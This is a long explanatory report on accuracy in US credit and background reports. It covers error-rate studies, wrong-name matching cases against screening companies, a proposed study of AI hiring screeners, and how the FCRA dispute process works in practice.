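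In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of those who managed to check their reports found an error, and 27% found one about a debt. This does not show that errors had more than doubled since 2021, because the participants were not nationally representative, as the organisation acknowledged in *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors on credit reports* (2024). The figures are also self-reported, without the disputes and rescoring that reduced the FTC's figure from 26% to 5%.

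Complaints to the CFPB about errors in credit reports rose from about 308,000 in 2021 to nearly 645,000 in 2023, according to CBS News' *As credit report errors climb, advocates urge consumers to conduct "credit checkups"*. The increase could mean that there were more errors, or that more people knew how to complain.

### An equivalent study for AI screening

The pymetrics study measured how often one vendor's software turned people down for every position, but it could not show whether those rejections were right. A study modeled on the FTC's could answer part of that question.

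Researchers should draw the sample from a list of everyone the vendor's software evaluated in a given year, for any deployer. Recruiting from employers' interview lists instead would miss the people the software was most likely to have misjudged. The researchers would also have to try harder to recruit low scorers, as the FTC did. Only 2.2% of people in its lowest score band took part, compared with 6.7% in one of the highest. To learn about a foundation model, researchers would need several vendors that build on it and, for comparison, some that use a different one.

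A thousand people would be enough to estimate the overall rate roughly. With the FTC's sample, the 5.2% figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. Comparing employers or racial groups would take several times as many people. At a response rate of 4%, recruiting 10,000 participants would require about 250,000 invitations.

Researchers should report error rates both per application and per person, because the gap between them shows whether the same people are affected repeatedly. Suppose everyone applies to three employers that use the same vendor, and 10% of the evaluations rely on a false fact. If the vendor stores one profile for each person and reuses it, the same 10% of people have an error in all three evaluations. If the software rereads the résumé for each application and makes independent mistakes, about 27% of people have at least one error. Researchers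 should also report rates for each deployer, because pooling can hide differences, as it did at pymetrics.

#### What to check the software against

The FTC relied on disputes because it had no affordable alternative. A vendor that denies being a consumer reporting agency may not have a dispute process. Researchers could instead check every fact in the profile with the applicant, using a degree certificate, a payslip or a letter from a former employer. If neither the researchers nor the applicant knew the score, they would have no reason to look only for harmful errors, so they would also find the kind of error in people's favour that the FTC mostly missed.

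The number of false profiles would depend partly on how many sources the vendor uses. Turner and colleagues give the example of a bureau that combines ten sources, each with an error on 1% of people. Close to 10% of its files will contain an error, even though the bureau adds none of its own. A vendor that collects facts from job boards, professional networks and employers' records would have the same problem.

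To test the software's predictions, deployers would have to interview or hire a small random share of the applicants it scored low, and later compare their performance with that of high scorers. Many employers would probably refuse. Without such an experiment, the study could check documents to measure factual errors and their effect on scores, but it could not measure whether the scores predict job performance.

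#### Rerunning the model

The counterpart of FICO's frozen file is a complete copy of what the software used at the time: the applicant's profile, the job description, the employer's settings and the exact version of the model. Researchers would then:

1. Run the original inputs again several times, to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.
2. Correct the false facts, leave everything else alone, and run the same version again.
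3. Apply the deployer's rule to both scores, to see whether the correction would have changed the decision.

The first step matters for language models because the same profile may score 2.5 on one run and 3 on another, in which case a half-point rise after one correction means little. If an employer reads only the top fifty applications, the third step would also require the scores of all the other applicants. It would show that when a correction moves one person into the top fifty, someone else drops out.

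Rerunning the same version would not reveal a coding error like Equifax's in 2022, because the faulty software would produce the same wrong results. To find such errors, researchers would need to compare the vendor's calculation with an independent one.

Turner and colleagues suggested adding false items to credit reports to see how many of them people notice. Researchers could test AI screening in a similar way, for example by adding a false one-year employment gap to copies of real profiles and measuring how the scores change. No employer would see the altered copies, so the test would not affect anyone's application. It would show how much a given error affects scores, but not how often such errors occur.

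#### Following one person across deployers

The FTC inferred the harm from score brackets without observing any loan decisions, and score brackets cannot show whether the same person lost out repeatedly. Suppose false facts push 60 applications below employers' cut-offs. Those applications could belong to 60 people who each lost one chance out of five, or to 12 people who each lost all five. To tell the difference, researchers would need to link each participant's applications and record which employers offered an interview. They could then count how many cases of systemic rejection would disappear if the facts were corrected.

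The FTC's privacy arrangements would be a good starting point. Its staff saw scores and study numbers but no names, while the contractor that mailed the invitations saw names but no credit information. A study of several vendors would need a separate organisation to work out which records belonged to the same person. That organisation would have to check its matches carefully, because a false match would merge two people's rejections and create the pattern the researchers were looking for.

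#### The data it would need

No single company has everything that such a study requires:

- Vendors have the list of applicants, their profiles and scores, and the old versions of the software.
- Deployers know their own cut-offs, how many applications they read, and whom they interviewed and hired.
- Foundation model providers control whether a model that a vendor used last year is still available to run.
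- Applicants have the documents, and would have to consent to their use.

The bureaus gave the FTC its sample voluntarily, and FICO did the rescoring as part of the research team. An AI vendor fighting a lawsuit such as Kistler's has much less reason to help, because every confirmed error could become evidence against it. A law that ordered this study would probably have to give the researchers a right to the data, a right that Consumer Reports found missing from the 2003 bill. It would also have to require companies to keep inputs and model versions from before the study began.

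## Wrong matches in background checks and tenant screening

Lenders usually report a loan with the borrower's Social Security number, but most courts leave that number out of their public records. A company that checks applicants for convictions or evictions therefore often has little more than a name and date of birth to tell whose record it has found.

### From the courthouse to the landlord

LexisNexis Screening Solutions, which runs checks for employers, searches its own database of raw criminal records from courts and other government agencies. *David Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solution* (Rogers, 2016) reports that the company was selling about 10 million criminal reports a year in 2012. An employer enters the applicant's details in an order form, and software looks for matching records.

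Other companies buy records from a supplier. TransUnion's rental screening company bought eviction records from another part of LexisNexis and kept them in its own database, according to the FTC and CFPB's *Complaint* (2023). AppFolio, which sells tenant reports to property managers, kept no such database. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) describes it as a reseller that relied on a supplier, CoreLogic, to find records and match them to applicants. A landlord who changes screening companies may therefore still get records from the same supplier, with the same mistakes.

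After matching, software filters out unlikely results. RealPage, another tenant-screening company, removed records that didn't match the applicant's gender, if the application stated it, and most records from states with no link to the applicant or the property. It compiled each report automatically and sent it to the landlord immediately or almost immediately, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018).

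### 125,000 people called David Smith

More than 125,000 people in the United States are called David Smith. If their births were spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days, each would share an exact date of birth with about four others. If only 100 people had a name, each would have about a 0.3% chance of sharing a date of birth with another of them.

Suppose five David Smiths share a birth date and one of them has a conviction. A search on name and date of birth finds that conviction whichever of the five applies for a job, so the result is wrong for four of them. Any looser rule brings in many more people:

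| What has to match | Other David Smiths who would match |
|---|---|
| Exact date of birth, and a middle name that one in 20 has | 0.2 |
| Exact date of birth | 4 |
| Day and month of birth, and the year to within one | 13 |
| Month and year of birth | 130 |
| Year of birth | 1,560 |
| Name alone | 125,000 |

Only namesakes with a record can cause a false match, and filtering by state removes many of those. But names go in and out of fashion, so a David Smith born when the name was popular has more namesakes his own age than these averages suggest.

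Companies have good reason to accept inexact matches, because a search that required a perfect match would miss real convictions. Court clerks misspell names and mistype dates, people marry and change their names, and some records give only a year of birth.

### Smith v. LexisNexis

David Alan Smith was a delivery driver for a distributor that Great Lakes Wine and Spirits bought in 2012. Great Lakes offered him another job at $11 an hour, subject to a criminal record check. He gave the company his full name, but it left out his middle name when it ordered the check from LexisNexis, whose order form made that field optional. The search found the fraud conviction of a David Oscar Smith, born on the same day in 1965.

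The human resources director at Great Lakes was suspicious of the report but still rejected Smith, because she thought it was up to him to get LexisNexis to correct it. After he faxed his driver's licence to LexisNexis, the company removed the conviction from the report. He started work six weeks after the rejection.

A jury awarded him $75,000 in compensation, only $2,640 of it for lost wages, and $300,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge halved the punitive damages. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, upheld the compensation and cancelled the punitive damages. Judge Rogers, writing for the court, called it a close call whether LexisNexis had been negligent under section 1681e(b). The deciding fact was that the company could easily have required a middle name, since its form already had a box for one. LexisNexis also had a credit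 report in the name of "David A. Smith" when it sent out David Oscar Smith's conviction.

LexisNexis argued that its procedures met or exceeded industry standards and that it relied on employers for complete information. It also said it could not reasonably investigate every discrepancy, because credit reports often list several versions of a name. The trial judge replied that a company cannot ignore discrepancies just because it has too many of them, according to *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions* by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting Smith.

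The company's dispute rate helped it more. Only 0.2% of its reports had ever been disputed, and the Sixth Circuit relied partly on this "remarkably low" rate when it ruled that the violation was not wilful.

At 10 million reports a year, a 0.2% dispute rate still means 20,000 disputed reports. Many reports presumably contain no criminal record, so they cannot contain a false match. If nine in ten had none, the dispute rate among the rest could be as high as 2%. Some people who find an error also never dispute it, as the FTC's first pilot on credit reports showed. But some of the 20,000 disputes were probably about records that were correct.

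### RealPage's matching rules

LexisNexis at least required an exact match on first name, last name and date of birth. The FTC alleged that RealPage, from 2012 to September 2017, required an exact match only on the last name. Its other rules were looser:

- A first name matched if it sounded similar or shared its first three letters. Anthony Jones matched Antonio Jones and Antoinette Jones if they had the same date of birth.
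- If either side lacked a middle name, a first name could match a middle name. Anthony Jones matched David Antonio Jones.
- The year of birth could be off by one if the rest of the date and the names matched.
- If a record gave only part of a date of birth, that part was enough. Brianna Smith, born on October 15, 1967, matched a Brittany Smith born at some point in 1967.

If the applicant's credit report listed a maiden name, RealPage searched under that name too. This is a sensible way to find real convictions, but each extra name also brings in records of other people who share it.

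Some reports included sex offender registry photographs of several different people, under different names. Anyone who looked at such a report would have seen at once that something was wrong. The FTC alleged that RealPage had no procedure for assessing its results, and that it received disputes about false matches without fixing the cause.

RealPage settled for $3 million without admitting wrongdoing. RealPage (2018) said that the FTC had questioned a "minuscule fraction" of its results and could not point to any earlier guidance it should have followed. It said the whole industry struggled to match records to people with common last names, because most courts withhold Social Security and driver's licence numbers. It had introduced new matching software in September 2017, so the settlement did not require it to change its current practices.

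The complaint about guidance has some merit. The three big credit bureaus had agreed with several state attorneys general to add a record to a credit file only if it matched on a Social Security number or date of birth. Tenant screening had no such standard, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles claims alleging tenant background screening company* (2020). But RealPage could have recognized without guidance that Anthony and Antoinette Jones were probably different people.

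### AppFolio and the contract with CoreLogic

AppFolio's case shows how a data supplier and its buyer can both fail to take responsibility for matching records to the right person. AppFolio's contract with CoreLogic included a warning that some criminal records would appear to match an applicant but belong to someone else. The contract required AppFolio to make reasonable efforts to verify the records before anyone was turned down, or to get its customers to do so. CoreLogic supplied its data "as is", with no guarantee of accuracy.

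The US Department of Justice alleged that AppFolio knew little about how CoreLogic matched records and did too little to check them, a failing much like Equifax's with its supplier of bankruptcy records. AppFolio's reports included records of people whose names and dates of birth differed from the applicant's, as well as cases that were listed more than once or had missing or wrong outcomes. Until at least June 2019, some reports also included evictions and arrests more than seven years old, which the Act generally forbids.

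AppFolio paid $4.25 million in 2020. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had designed its matching and filtering for maximum possible accuracy (AppFolio, 2020). It had changed its main records supplier in 2019. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made harsher criticisms than those in the complaint. "This goes beyond sloppy – this is suspicious," Chopra (2020) wrote, given how different some of the names and birth dates were.

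### Right person, wrong record

A report can mislead a landlord even if every record in it belongs to the applicant. The FTC and CFPB accused TransUnion's rental screening company of four such faults in its eviction records.

It listed each event in a case as a separate entry. Suppose one landlord sued Ann and won, and another sued her but dropped the case. Her report would show four entries (two filings and two outcomes), and until April 2021 it could mix entries from the two cases together. A landlord who counted entries would think she had faced four evictions.

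It also listed some cases without an outcome months or years after a court had closed them, and reported some dismissed cases as won by the landlord. Criminal records have the same problem. Sarah Lageson, who studies them, told The Appeal, a news site, that an arrest can create a record even when no evidence supports it. If the charge is later dropped and nobody updates the copy, the person still appears to have an open case.

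Until at least early 2019, reports also had a misleading field called "Judgment Amount", which often contained the amount the landlord had claimed in the lawsuit. A tenant who had won could appear to owe money under a court order. The company renamed the field "Amount" in at least some reports, which removed the false statement but did not explain what the figure meant.

Finally, the company had no reliable way to remove cases that a court had sealed, meaning withdrawn from public view. It relied on updates from LexisNexis to show which records had disappeared, but those updates may have missed cases more than a year old in which the only entry was the landlord's original filing. According to the complaint, the company had notice of this gap by June 2018 but no procedure to close it until November 2021.

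The company had received tens of thousands of disputes about eviction records. It made several of its improvements only after the FTC formally demanded information. In October 2023 it agreed to pay $11 million to the people affected and a $4 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*. In a statement in WTOP's *TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks* (2023), TransUnion said the settlement reflected the agencies' "evolving regulatory objectives" and that it expected its changes to become industry standard.

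### Why a doubtful record stays in

A screening company has a commercial reason to include a record it is unsure about. If it misses a real conviction and the new employee steals, the employer may blame the company and switch to a competitor. But when the company reports someone else's conviction, the employer will often reject the applicant and never learn of the mistake. At Great Lakes, even a director who doubted the report left the applicant to deal with it.

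Suppose that a missed record costs the company an average of $1,000 in lost business, and a false one costs it $50 in staff time. The company then does better financially by including any record with more than about a 5% chance of belonging to the applicant. A conviction that could equally belong to any of five David Smiths has a 20% chance of being the applicant's, so the company includes it. If the company also had to pay $2,640 for each false record, the amount Smith lost in wages, it would do better to include only records with more than about a 73% chance of belonging to the applicant.

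The $1,000 and $50 figures are invented, and a company with a reputation for false matches could also lose clients. But as long as the applicant bears most of the harm from a false record, a company that considers only its own costs will accept matches on too little evidence.

### Lageson and Stewart's comparison

The best-known independent test of these reports is small, covering 101 people. Lageson and Stewart (2023), in *The problem with criminal records*, compared each person's official state records with two private background checks and interviewed participants about the effects. One check came from a company regulated by the Act, of the kind an employer or landlord would use, and the other from an unregulated source, such as the "people search" websites that anyone can use.

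On the regulated checks, 60% of participants had at least one false positive, meaning a charge that was not in their official record, compared with 50% on the unregulated checks. About 90% had at least one false negative, a real charge that the private check left out, according to the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*.

With 101 people, the 60% has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way. The regulated check may not have been worse than the unregulated one, but nothing in the study suggests that regulation made it better. Measuring the effect of regulation would require comparing more companies of each kind, since one careful or careless supplier could account for the result.

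The 60% is also not the share of all job applicants with a false record. At least about 90% of participants must have had a charge in their official record, because a check can leave out a real charge only if the person has one. A company has more chances to confuse, duplicate or misreport a case when someone has a long record than when they have none. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often companies attribute someone else's conviction to people like Smith, who have none of their own.

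The commercial explanation does not easily account for the false negatives, because companies that included everything they could should miss few real charges. The seven-year limit may explain some omissions, but the high rate suggests that poor data and poor matching cause many of the errors. A company that fails to link a real conviction to the right person may well link it to someone else. Looser matching would catch more of the missed charges but would also produce more false ones.

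### The guidance on name-only matching

In November 2021 the CFPB, by then headed by Chopra, published the kind of guidance RealPage had complained it lacked. It said in an advisory opinion that a company that matches records to people by name alone is not following reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy. In January 2024 it added in another opinion that companies needed procedures to keep duplicates and sealed records out of their reports and to include a case's outcome if it had one.

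Both opinions were among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew on May 12, 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* includes the name-only matching opinion among the notable withdrawals, and LexBlog lists the background screening opinion. The CFPB said that the withdrawals were not necessarily final and that its review would continue, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

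The withdrawal did not make name-only matching lawful. LexisNexis lost the negligence claim in *Smith* even though it had matched on date of birth as well as name. The cases against RealPage and AppFolio also predate both opinions. But a company accused of a wilful violation can now argue, as RealPage did, that no guidance in force specified which matching rules to use.

### What had to change, and what a language model could copy

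The court in *Smith* awarded money and did not order LexisNexis to change its form. RealPage and AppFolio mainly had to promise to comply with the Act. The order against TransUnion's company is much more specific. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2023) requires the company to have written procedures to keep out sealed cases, duplicate filings and eviction cases with no final outcome. The company may report a sum of money only if the sum reflects a final judgment or a payment towards one. It must look for common causes behind disputes and tell people which suppliers their records came from. A committee must meet at least quarterly and report regularly to the parent company's board.

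Now suppose that a vendor uses a language model to read web pages and documents about a job applicant called David Smith. Most of the safeguards from these cases have a counterpart:

| Safeguard | Case | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Require a middle name | LexisNexis | Use a page only if it also matches a detail that the applicant supplied, such as a past employer |
| Look for conflicting identities | RealPage, AppFolio | Check whether the pages describe people with different ages, faces or careers |
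| Count each case once | TransUnion | Treat ten articles about one arrest as one arrest |
| Leave out cases with no outcome | TransUnion | Disregard news of a charge unless another source gives the result |
| Label sums of money correctly | TransUnion | Check that a summary does not turn a landlord's claim into a debt |
| Name the suppliers | TransUnion | Keep a list of every page the model read |
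| Remove sealed records | TransUnion | Delete stored pages, though this does not change what the model learned in training |

Matching is harder on the web in one respect, because few pages give a date of birth. A search for David Smith therefore starts near the bottom of the earlier table, with up to 125,000 candidates. A vendor that linked an applicant to a namesake's GitHub account would be making much the same kind of false match as one that linked Smith to a Florida conviction, though the applicant might find it harder to notice.

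A language model can also use evidence that a fixed rule ignores. One of the two sources for David Oscar Smith's record was the Florida Department of Corrections. If the department's dates showed him in prison while David Alan Smith was driving a delivery truck, a model that read both histories could flag the conflict, even without a middle name.

The disadvantage is that nobody can read the model's matching rule. The FTC could read RealPage's rules and see that they would match Brianna Smith with Brittany Smith. To find the equivalent mistakes in a language model, a vendor or regulator would have to test it on many pairs of people with the same or similar names, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

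Sealed records are the hardest item in the table. A vendor can delete a saved news article about an arrest once a court has sealed the case. But if the foundation model provider trained the model on that article, the model may still associate the name with the crime. Telling the model to use only the supplied documents may not keep that association from affecting the score, and the vendor would struggle to tell from a single score whether it had. It would be safer for one program to confirm that the documents are about the right David Smith, and for the vendor to then replace his name with a code before a model scores them.

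## How a person learns of a report and disputes it

David Alan Smith got another man's conviction removed from his background check by faxing his driver's licence to LexisNexis. He could do that because he knew that the report existed and which company had produced it. The Act gives everyone a right to know both, mostly through notices from the deployer, and a right to dispute the report's contents.

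Suppose Ann applies for a job at an insurance company, which orders a credit report on her. The report lists an unpaid card debt of $3,000. Ann settled that debt two years ago, when the card company accepted $1,800 and confirmed it in a letter.

### What the employer has to tell her

Before ordering the report, the insurer must tell Ann that it may do so, in a written document that contains nothing else, and get her written permission. Section 1681b(b) of the U.S. Code lets her sign on the same document, but the insurer cannot put the notice in the middle of an application form.

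If the insurer then plans to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a written description of her rights, according to the Act's text on Justia, a legal website. The Act sets no number of days for her to respond, but lawyers at Fisher Phillips describe the wait as "a reasonable period of time". This is the only step that gives Ann a chance to prevent the harm. If she sends the settlement letter right away, the insurer can decide she is right and hire her without waiting for the bureau, but it doesn't have to believe her or hold the job open. Lenders and landlords don't have to send a copy first, so their applicants usually learn of a report only after the decision.

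Once the insurer has rejected Ann, section 1681m requires a second notice. It must name the agency and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell Ann that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors, as Mithal told the Senate. The insurer may give this notice by phone, according to Mastercard's *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which reproduces official guidance for companies that use reports. The insurer does not have to identify the entry that counted against her, although a lender would have to give specific reasons under a different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

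These notices are required only if the report comes from a consumer reporting agency. The Act has a weaker rule for a lender that refuses someone because of information from another kind of company. The lender must tell the applicant that they can ask in writing, within 60 days, what the information was about. This rule covers consumer credit, not jobs, so it would not help Kistler if the court decides that Eightfold is not an agency.

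### What she can see

Section 1681g gives Ann a right to receive, on request, all the information in her file and the sources of that information. The sources matter because they may be the only ones who can confirm a mistake. Orrick's *3rd Circuit* (2022) reports that in *Kelly v. RealPage*, renters said RealPage had refused to correct their reports unless they "obtained proof of the error from [the defendant's] sources". RealPage had not told them who the sources were, according to Inside Class Actions' *Third Circuit Further Refines Its Ascertainability Requirement* (2022). A trial judge refused to let the renters sue as a class, partly because the judge thought they had to ask specifically for their "file". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, rejected that reading in August 2022.

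An agency can leave scores out of the file, but section 1681g has a separate rule for credit scores. The agency must give anyone who asks for their credit score the number, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered their score, in order of importance. The number of recent credit inquiries can be listed as a fifth factor if it also lowered the score. The rule covers only scores that lenders use to predict how someone will handle credit, so it does not apply to a Match Score.

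Companies usually state the key factors in standard phrases known as reason codes, such as one for card balances that are too high. A simple score might give up to 100 points for paying on time, 60 for a long credit history and 50 for using little of the available credit. If Ann gets 40, 55 and 20 points, she has lost 60, 5 and 30, so her first reason is late payment and her second is high balances. A company could also compare her points with an average borrower's, which might change the order. With both methods, the reasons are calculated from the same points as the score.

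### The dispute procedure

Ann now writes to the bureau and encloses the settlement letter. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, which is section 1681i of the Act, sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the bureau must do |
|---|---|
| 5 business days after it receives the dispute | Notify the card company and pass on all relevant information from Ann |
| 30 days after it receives the dispute | Finish a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge |
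| Up to 15 days later | The same, if Ann sent more relevant information during the first 30 days |
| 5 business days after it finishes | Send Ann the result and a revised report |

The 1970 version required only a reinvestigation "within a reasonable period of time". Congress added the 30-day limit in 1996, and in 2003 it also required the reinvestigation itself to be reasonable. The bureau can refuse a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, including one with too little detail to investigate, but it has to give Ann its reasons and list the information it still needs.

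Once the bureau passes on the dispute, the card company must investigate, review what the bureau sent and report back under section 1681s-2(b). If it finds its information was wrong or incomplete, it must also tell the other nationwide bureaus it gave that information to.

If the entry for the debt proves inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must delete or correct it. The rule on unverifiable items puts the burden of proof on the companies, so the bureau must remove the entry if the card company has lost its records or doesn't reply.

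The bureau may put a deleted debt back only if the furnisher certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and it must tell Ann within five business days of doing so. It must also have reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing without that certification. Ann can have the bureau notify employers that received the old report in the past two years, and anyone else who received it in the past six months, of the deletion, but she has to name them.

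If she loses the dispute, she can add a short statement of her side, which later reports must include or summarise. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. An employer might read the statement, but an automated score would probably not reflect it.

Courts still disagree about which disputes a bureau has to investigate. The Act refers to "any item of information" in a file. The CFPB's *Nelson v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* describes a brief in which the agency and the FTC argued, against Experian's reading, that this includes names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Another argument is about whether bureaus and furnishers must resolve legal disputes. In Illinois, a woman said that her card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her, but that her reports still showed a growing debt. The three bureaus called this a legal disagreement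 about the card contract. She replied that they needed only her statements and "simple arithmetic", and the court let her case continue, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ritz v. Nissan* reports that the Third Circuit could have decided the question of legal disputes in May 2025 but left it open.

### How a dispute becomes a code

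The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against Experian describes what usually happens to a dispute like Ann's. Experian typically handles more than a million disputes a month. Its staff can correct an entry themselves if a person's documents are conclusive, but they settle only a minority of disputes that way. For the rest, Experian sends the furnisher a one-page electronic form through a web platform called e-OSCAR. The form identifies the person and the account, gives the reason for the dispute as a three-digit code, and sometimes includes a short description or attached documents. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code to confirm, change or delete the entry. The two companies usually have no other contact about the dispute.

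If Ann used Experian's website, she could not choose "settled" as her reason. The site told people who had settled a debt to select "Account paid in full", which Experian then converted into code 106. The card company would learn only that she disputed the account's status or history. Experian's staff used a more specific code, 010 for settlements, when disputes arrived by phone or post. The CFPB alleges that staff also sometimes failed to attach people's documents, in which case the card company would never see Ann's letter.

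An employee at the card company would then probably look up the account, find $3,000 outstanding and confirm the entry. That check shows that the bureau copied the record correctly, but Ann's complaint is that the record itself is wrong.

The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted answers from furnishers that could not be right. In some answers, the overdue amount was larger than the total debt. In others, the date the borrower first fell behind was a month after the date the account was paid off. The CFPB also alleges that Experian sometimes edited such answers by fixed rules to make them look consistent, without asking the furnisher what had happened.

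The letters Experian sent afterwards could be just as unhelpful. Some said that an item "was either updated or deleted". Others had the word "updated" above two copies of the entry, one from before and one from after, with no visible difference between them.

A deleted debt could also reappear on a credit report. If the card company deleted Ann's debt and then sold the account to a debt collector, the collector could report it again under its own name. Experian's safeguards stopped only the original furnisher from reporting the debt again, according to the CFPB, although comparing the original lender's name, the amounts and the date of the first missed payment would have caught many of these cases.

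### The CFPB's case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian over these practices on January 7, 2025. It also alleged that between January 2018 and October 2021 the company failed to forward more than 2 million disputes to furnishers on time or at all. At a million disputes a month, that would be about 4% of the total. The agency also objected to Experian's policy on "hard inquiries", the entries that show when someone has applied for credit. Experian generally refused to investigate those unless the person alleged fraud or identity theft.

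Experian's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Complaint* (2025) described the 2 million disputes and a few similar problems as pandemic-era issues that affected a fraction of the company's disputes. Experian said it had found and fixed these problems itself and had reported most of them to the CFPB. The agency had promised not to sue bureaus that made good-faith efforts to investigate disputes during the pandemic. But the pandemic can't explain all the alleged problems. Experian allegedly deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries without a timely investigation between February 2019 and February 2020, before the pandemic had disrupted most American offices.

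Experian also argued, more persuasively, that the CFPB had examined its dispute system for a decade, had even approved some of the practices it now attacked, and had never sued over them. It objected too that the agency wanted bureaus to act as tribunals. A bureau is badly placed to decide whether Ann or the card company is telling the truth, but it can notice that an overdue amount exceeds the whole debt, or look up a bankruptcy in court records, without acting as a tribunal.

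Experian argued that the CFPB must first show that some entry was inaccurate. Judge Michelle Williams Court of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected that argument on May 5, 2025. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), she agreed that private plaintiffs must show an inaccuracy but held that the CFPB does not have to, because it enforces the law for the public.

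She dismissed the claims about 2018 to 2021 as too late, but let the CFPB try again. Orrick's *District court grants partial CFPB win in credit reporting case* (2025) explains that she also dismissed two claims that Experian's practices were unfair under a separate consumer protection law, because the CFPB had not shown substantial injury. She did not dismiss the claim that Experian unfairly let deleted debts return.

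The CFPB continued the case while withdrawing dozens of guidance documents that spring. Its amended claims relied on an agreement to extend the time limit, but the agreement named a different Experian company. On October 22 the court accepted that this could have been a shared mistake, which a court can correct, and let the case proceed. Experian denied all wrongdoing in November and asked for a jury trial, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025). The latest step listed in the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* is a January 26, 2026 ruling on some of Experian's defences, made while the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

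### Too many disputes, and some false ones

In 2023, the CFPB received roughly one complaint about credit report errors for every 20 disputes that Experian alone typically handles in a year. A complaint can give a failed dispute a second chance, because the Act requires the CFPB to forward certain complaints to the nationwide bureaus, which must check whether they met their obligations and report back. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB said in August 2026 it would stop publishing complaints in people's own words. Others can therefore learn less from them. ProPublica (2026) describes the change as part of a friendlier approach to business under the Trump administration.

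Consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of disputes over credit reporting, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

Bureaus also have to deal with dishonest disputes. Credit repair firms charge people to improve their credit reports and may send large numbers of disputes, including some about genuine debts. This is worth trying because bureaus must delete items that can't be verified. Suppose a firm disputes a real late payment every month, and each time there is a 5% chance that the bank fails to answer. Over a year, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The bureau can reject repeated disputes as frivolous, and the bank can have the entry restored if it certifies that the entry is accurate, but both take work.

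A more direct method is to falsely claim identity theft, which the industry calls "credit washing". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) cites the FTC's March 2022 action against a credit repair operation that had filed fake identity theft complaints. In January 2026 the FTC warned about influencers who promote an illegal trick to "fix" credit reports.

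A bureau that treats disputes with suspicion will stop some fraud, but it will also turn away honest people. A bureau that forwards disputes automatically does not have to judge who is honest, but it leaves the decision to the furnisher.

### *Kaplan v. Trans Union*

Lesley Kaplan's dispute over a charge of more than $900 at Target may decide how suspicious a bureau can be of a consumer's dispute. Kaplan believed somebody had used her Wells Fargo card without permission in spring 2023, so she reported it to the police and the FTC. When the charge appeared as a debt on her TransUnion credit report, she sent TransUnion copies of the police and FTC reports and proof of her identity.

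The Act has a faster procedure for identity theft than for ordinary disputes. Once a bureau has the required documents, it must block the information within four business days. It may decline if it "reasonably determines" that the request was a mistake or a material misrepresentation, or that the person got goods, services or money from the transaction. TransUnion declined Kaplan's request in a form letter that listed all three grounds, joined by "and/or", so she could not tell which one the bureau thought applied to her.

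TransUnion then treated her request as an ordinary dispute. It asked Wells Fargo, concluded that the charge was legitimate and kept it on her report. The charge came off her card account only in October 2024, after she settled the matter with Wells Fargo herself. In the meantime, TransUnion sent Barclays a report that included the charge.

In *Kaplan v. Trans Union, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026), Judge Wendy Beetlestone let Kaplan sue on behalf of about 281,000 people who had received similar letters. She read the Act as requiring a bureau to block first and decide afterwards whether the block was justified. She also held that private plaintiffs can win only damages under these provisions, not a court order to change the procedure.

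The Chamber supports TransUnion's answer in a brief that two other groups joined. TransUnion says the Act lets a bureau either decline to block information or cancel a block later, and that the first option would mean little if every request led to a block. This is a good argument from the wording, but even on that reading TransUnion must reasonably determine that one of the three grounds applies, and a letter that lists all three is weak evidence that anyone did. The Chamber also argues that the judge should have asked how many of the 281,000 were actually harmed.

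The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed to hear the appeal in its *Order Granting Rule 23f Petition* (2026), dated June 25. The same groups filed another brief for TransUnion on October 8, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Kaplan v. TransUnion* (2026). The appeal concerns only the identity theft procedure. Kaplan's own claim about TransUnion's reinvestigation is not part of the class action.

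*Norman v. TransUnion, LLC* (2023) is a class action that does concern reinvestigation. A federal judge refused to dissolve the class or to rule out a wilful violation, and found that TransUnion had not shown that its reading of the Act was objectively reasonable.

### One correction for every later employer

Despite these faults, about four in five of the people who filed disputes in the FTC's 2012 study got at least some change to their reports. Once the bureau removes Ann's old debt, every lender and employer that later orders a report from it gets the corrected version, even if Ann doesn't know who they are. If ten employers had each kept their own mistaken notes about her, she would have to find and correct all ten.

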